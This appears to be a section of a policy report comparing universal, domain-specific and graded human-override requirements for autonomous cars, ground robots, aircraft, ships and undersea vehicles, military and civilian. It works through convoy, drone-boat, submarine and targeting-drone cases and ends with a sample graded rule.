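Nobody seems to have proposed a single requirement for all vehicles, so the argument for one is constructed. The campaign for human control of weapons comes closest. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) counts 36 of 58 submissions from states and international bodies in favour of a standard of human control. That standard would apply only to weapons, and it might not include a stop, since limits set before launch could satisfy it. According to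 Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, told a UN meeting that phrases such as "meaningful human control" are shorthand that need more specific obligations to give them substance.

The first premise is sound. Stopping is often worse than continuing for an aircraft in flight or a robot under fire, and nobody can guarantee that a stop command will reach a vehicle that is deep underwater or whose communications are jammed.

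Two officers' mistakes about Pentagon policy give some support to the premise about simplicity. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that the policy required a human to authorise every engagement. The policy contained no such rule. A four-star general made a similar mistake about lethal force. Both officers had mistaken a complicated policy for a simple one, which suggests that people remember simple rules better. But a commander who wrongly believes that a human must authorise every engagement may not check whether one has.

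### A separate rule for each domain

The argument for separate rules has three premises: the medium a vehicle moves through largely determines its radio link and its safe state, vehicles in the same medium are similar enough to share a rule, and each medium already has regulators who know it well. These premises are also constructed for this report, but civil regulators do divide vehicles by medium. UNECE writes rules for cars, IMO for ships, and aviation authorities for drones. This is probably because governments assigned each of them one kind of vehicle, not because anyone compared the alternatives.

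Separate rules for each domain can still be uniform across countries. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), supporters of the new road rules say the rules prevent fragmented national approaches and give manufacturers clarity.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes a good case for treating the sea separately. It argues that policymakers had neglected problems that are different or more acute there, above all the lack of communication underwater. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that one rule would suit the whole sea. Most of the sea is empty, but the places where navies want to operate, such as the Red Sea, are often crowded. This weakens some experts' view that the sea is "uncluttered" and therefore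 a low-risk place to try out autonomous weapons. Different legal regimes also apply on the high seas and in coastal waters.

Weapons can also move between domains. UNIDIR gives the example of Aegis, a highly automated air and missile defence system designed for ships and later adapted for land. A regulator who had approved such a system because few civilians sail near warships would have to reassess it for use on land.

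Regulators already set different requirements within a single domain. GlobalAutoRegs reports that expert groups on the UN vehicle rules concluded that delivery robots and urban shuttles may need a separate category. IMO's code for autonomous ships sets connectivity requirements for each phase of a voyage, so a freighter may need a better link in harbour than in mid-ocean. The code also calls for layers of protection proportionate to the risk. The oldest example is the 1907 treaty on naval mines, which applies its one-hour limit to drifting mines but not to anchored ones.

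### One rule whose form depends on the vehicle and its use

Five factors determine whether an override is useful: the time available, the safe state, the link, the people exposed, and the consequences of a wrongful stop. The argument for a graded rule is that these factors vary as much within a domain as between domains, and that a regulator can measure them well enough to base requirements on them.

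Zachary Kallenborn, a US policy analyst who studies drones, comes close to this position. In a 2023 interview with Breaking Defense, he asked how risk and defensive value differ between an undersea drone that hunts submarines, a huge DARPA swarm, and a robot dog with a gun. He was explaining why the Pentagon needed a working group of experts on autonomous weapons, and did not answer the question. In Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024), he also said that the term "autonomous weapon" covers too much, from things that are probably very significant to things that may not matter at all.

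The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also grades weapons by what they do, regardless of domain. As CSIS explains, software that only improves a weapon's guidance or navigation doesn't make it autonomous. But the grades mainly determine which weapons senior officials must review. Nobody seems to have proposed a graded override requirement for all vehicles, civilian and military, so that version of the position is hypothetical.

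The table compares the five kinds of vehicle.

| Vehicle | Time available | Safe state | Link | People exposed | Cost of a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | About 1.4 seconds for a hazard 30 m ahead at 47 km/h; at least 10 seconds for a planned handover | Parked out of traffic; sometimes stopped in its lane | None needed for people on board; mobile network for remote staff | Occupants, pedestrians, other drivers | A crash from behind, or a blocked fire engine |
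| Ground robot | Seconds for someone standing beside it | Stationary, brakes on, power off; not on stairs or under fire | Radio, which an enemy can jam; a button on the hull | Soldiers or pedestrians nearby | A blocked convoy, a stranded casualty, or capture |
| Aircraft | About 4 seconds in a fighter's dive; often minutes after a lost link | Landed at a suitable site; a drone can hover until its battery runs low | Radio or satellite, which terrain or jamming can cut | Anyone on board, people below, other aircraft | Loss of the aircraft, and possibly deaths below |
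| Surface ship | About 4 seconds beside a runaway boat; hours when drifting off a coast | At anchor in shallow water; elsewhere, often moving slowly | Radio or satellite, which can fail a week from port | Crews of other vessels, and any crew on board | A collision, a grounding, or capture |
| Undersea vehicle | Minutes in a torpedo run; up to two days between contacts on a patrol | At the surface, if no ice, ship or enemy is there | Sound over short distances; one-way radio near the surface; sometimes a wire | Crews of ships and submarines nearby | A vehicle trapped under ice, captured, or in a ship's path |

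The time available to intervene varies widely even within a single domain. A drifting ship may have hours, but a rule based on that would not have helped the captain of the support boat in Channel Islands Harbor. The domain matters most for the communications link, because seawater blocks ordinary radio for every submerged vehicle, although a wire-guided torpedo still has a better link than many drones.

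### Four cases that cross domains

Suppose an army sends eight uncrewed trucks down a public motorway. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN regulation on automated driving covers goods vehicles in all three weight classes, but many countries exempt vehicles built for their armed forces from civilian approval. Although any of the trucks could carry out a universal stop command by braking, stopping the leader in its lane would leave seven others to brake behind it. With 15-metre trucks and 50-metre gaps, the convoy would be 470 metres long. The stop command should reach all eight trucks and send them to the same exit.

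A rule for land vehicles can't require army supply trucks to respond to a lost signal in the same way everywhere. On a motorway they should leave the road and stop, but in a combat area they may have to keep moving. They should treat every road as public until a commander orders otherwise. If somebody forgets to change the setting in a combat area, the army may lose supplies, but if they leave the combat setting on when the trucks return to public roads, heavy trucks that lose their signal would keep driving among civilian cars.

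IMO's code excludes warships and covers only cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). An armed drone boat in a shipping lane therefore falls outside the code on both counts. Such boats are no longer rare. A later UNIDIR study counted 60 programmes for uncrewed surface and undersea craft in 17 countries between 2019 and 2024, and more than 40 attacks.

Cutting the engine of an armed autonomous boat in a shipping lane could leave it in the path of a freighter. The boat's operator needs one command that switches off the weapon immediately and another that sends the boat to the edge of the lane with its lights, sensors and steering working. If the boat loses its link to the operator, it should do both by itself.

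A rule for ships would also have to settle whether the boat counts as a ship. UNIDIR says that the law of naval warfare treats vessels and weapons differently. A vessel has duties to help shipwrecked sailors after a fight, and it must spare an enemy that surrenders. If the boat is a weapon, the people who deploy it are responsible for using it lawfully. A boat that patrols for a month and then rams its target fits both descriptions. A graded rule can require the two commands without classifying the boat as either, although it wouldn't settle who has to rescue survivors.

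An uncrewed submarine might have to surface beside a ferry route. If it rises from 200 metres at 0.7 metres per second, the ascent takes almost five minutes, and a ferry doing 20 knots covers nearly 3 kilometres in that time. A universal stop that released a drop weight would bring the submarine up wherever it was. A rule written only for undersea vehicles could overlook the ferry because it is on the surface.

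The operator can forbid the submarine to surface within a strip around the ferry route, and widen the strip by the largest likely navigation error. This adds a kilometre on each side if the submarine has travelled 200 kilometres without a position fix and its error is 0.5% of the distance. The submarine should also listen for propellers, then pause at a depth of 30 metres and listen again, because a ferry covers about 440 metres during the rest of the ascent. UNIDIR notes that underwater sound can reveal a ship's type, speed and direction, but doubts that this works as well in congested waters. A submarine can't pause once it has dropped its ballast, so it should drop it only in failures that would otherwise sink it.

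An unarmed drone can find vehicles and send their positions to armed drones flying with it. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover unarmed vehicles. UNIDIR's *Uncrewed Aerial, Ground and Maritime Systems* (2023) likewise separates AI for navigation and identifying objects from the automation that operates weapons. For these drones the two can't be separated, because identifying an object is the first step of the attack.

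If an unarmed drone is locating targets for armed drones and the operator orders only the unarmed one home, the others may attack the last position it reported. A truck moving at 15 metres per second is 300 metres away after 20 seconds, and something else may have taken its place. An abort therefore has to reach every drone, and the armed drones should discard position reports after a few seconds. The same unarmed drone would need no abort if it were mapping a flood, so a single rule for aircraft would be too strict for flood mapping or too lax for targeting.

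### Rules that people ignore or exploit

A common worry is that people ignore uniform rules where they can't comply with them. If a navy had to be able to stop every submerged vehicle "at any time", it would probably read that as "at the next contact". Its officers might then treat rules they could follow just as loosely. The unresolved conflict over lost connections in IMO's code is already a version of this problem.

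Supporters of a universal rule could reply that it should be worded more broadly, to require that every vehicle "remain under human control". This wording has some value because it gives courts and the public a principle to hold governments to. But it also needs the specific obligations that Article 36 called for, and since those would differ between a robotaxi and a submarine, the rule would in practice be graded.

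A different weakness of graded rules is that designers will try to qualify for the most lenient category. Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment. Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon for self-defence and, if it wandered near enemy tanks, could fight them with a weapon that never had senior review.

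The 2023 directive also extended a review exemption for defences against fast or massed attacks to networked defences that are supervised remotely. Breaking Defense reads this as allowing the weapon to keep firing if the network fails and nobody is there to supervise it. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it relaxes the review for a weapon whose override is more likely to fail.

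It is hard to tell how often designers avoid senior review. In 2019 the Pentagon said it had not yet required any weapon to undergo this review. CSIS takes the absence of attempts as perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigor, but designers may equally have kept their weapons within the exemptions. The Pentagon's statement is weak evidence for either explanation because it fits both.

A regulator can make the requirements harder to avoid by applying the strictest level by default and requiring the developer to prove that a lower one is justified. The developer should submit that proof to people outside the programme, much as range safety staff control flight termination. The regulator should also consider whether a communication link is feasible, not whether the designer chose to fit one. UNIDIR similarly distinguishes between underwater communication that is impossible and communication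 that is unwelcome because it gives away the vehicle's position.

Universal and domain rules don't avoid this problem entirely. A shipowner who wants to escape IMO's code can build a ship of 499 tons.

### The military exemption

Military exemptions can leave nearby civilians protected by neither military nor civilian rules. In 2023 a Pentagon official told reporters that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover the science and technology phase, which includes field experiments. Breaking Defense listed the Sea Hunter and Overlord ships among the programmes still at that stage. An experimental warship could therefore sail near ferries without being covered by the directive or IMO's code. Failures are also likely during experiments, and the 2025 drone-boat accidents off California happened during Navy trials.

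Armed forces have good reasons to want exemptions for combat. An enemy who knew exactly how a vehicle responds to a stop command or a lost link could exploit that response, and a civil inspector has no way to judge what a convoy under fire should do. These reasons are much weaker for a military truck on a motorway in peacetime, and publishing what a drone boat does in a shipping lane reveals little about what it does in battle.

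Basing the exemption on what the vehicle is doing would make more sense than basing it on who owns it. Maritime law has precedents for this. The collision regulations apply to warships as well as merchant ships. The environmental part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea exempts warships, but UNIDIR points out that states must still ensure that their warships act consistently with the convention "so far as is reasonable and practicable". That wording leaves the navy to judge its own conduct. A stronger version would name the places where the civilian standard applies in full, such as public roads, harbours and marked shipping lanes, and allow exceptions only in armed conflict.

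### A sample graded requirement

The wording below is invented, and no regulator has proposed it. Here, a "stop" is a command that puts the vehicle in a state that is safe for its location, which for an aircraft may mean landing.

1. **Scope.** The operator must apply this requirement separately to the vehicle's movement and to any weapon, and again for each phase of a trip.
2. **Continuous stop.** If people outside the operation could come within the vehicle's reach, and a link or a physical control is feasible, a person must be able to stop it at any moment. An operator with several vehicles must be able to stop them all with one command.
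3. **Periodic contact.** If a continuous stop isn't feasible, or outsiders are very unlikely to be nearby, the vehicle must contact its operator at set intervals. Each interval must be shorter than the time in which the facts behind its orders are likely to change. If the vehicle misses a contact, it must switch off its weapon and go to a safe state.
4. **Advance limits only.** If periodic contact isn't feasible either, the vehicle may operate only within limits on time, area, targets and behaviour that a person set before launch.
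5. **Risk ceiling.** For a vehicle under clause 3 or 4, the chance of wrongly causing serious harm during a mission must stay below a published figure.
6. **Fast failures.** If harm can occur before a person could respond, an automatic response must deal with it, and the developer may not count the human stop as protection.
7. **Proof.** The developer must justify anything less than a continuous stop to an independent authority. Secrecy may lengthen the interval between contacts but may not eliminate contact. A vehicle that can't meet any of the three levels may not operate.

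Under this wording, Kallenborn's robot dog needs a continuous stop for its legs and its gun, including a button on its body, because people are likely to be near it. The swarm needs a single command that reaches every drone. The submarine hunter would usually qualify for periodic contact, and its permission to attack would lapse between contacts.

The independent authority would have to test each override with the people who will use it, because a tired sailor may be unable to use a stop that works for an engineer in a quiet laboratory. Puscas (2022), in *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that interfaces let operators monitor a remote system and take back control, but how well they work depends on training, design and the setting.

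The risk ceiling is the hardest part to apply. If the published figure were one wrong attack in 10,000 missions, the torpedo in the earlier example of armed undersea vehicles in waters with civilian traffic would just pass, at about 1 in 11,000. The three-week patrol would fail, at about one in ten, even if permission to attack lapsed after each contact. To pass, its software could misidentify no more than about one ship in 100,000, instead of one in a hundred. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 test encounters without a mistake.

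Few navies could run that many tests, so in busy waters the vehicle would have to patrol with its weapon off until an operator approved a particular target. A navy at war would object that an enemy submarine might escape in the meantime and sink a crewed ship. The government could set a higher ceiling for wartime, but it would have to publish and defend it.

The existing regulators could adopt these levels without merging. IMO plans to re-establish its working group on autonomous ships in December 2026 and, after gathering experience with the voluntary code, to develop the mandatory one in 2028. UNECE is working on remote assistance for cars over the same period. Its current regulation mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The two bodies could agree on what counts as a continuous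 stop and when periodic contact is enough, while UNECE decides where a car may stop in a tunnel and IMO decides when a ship should anchor.
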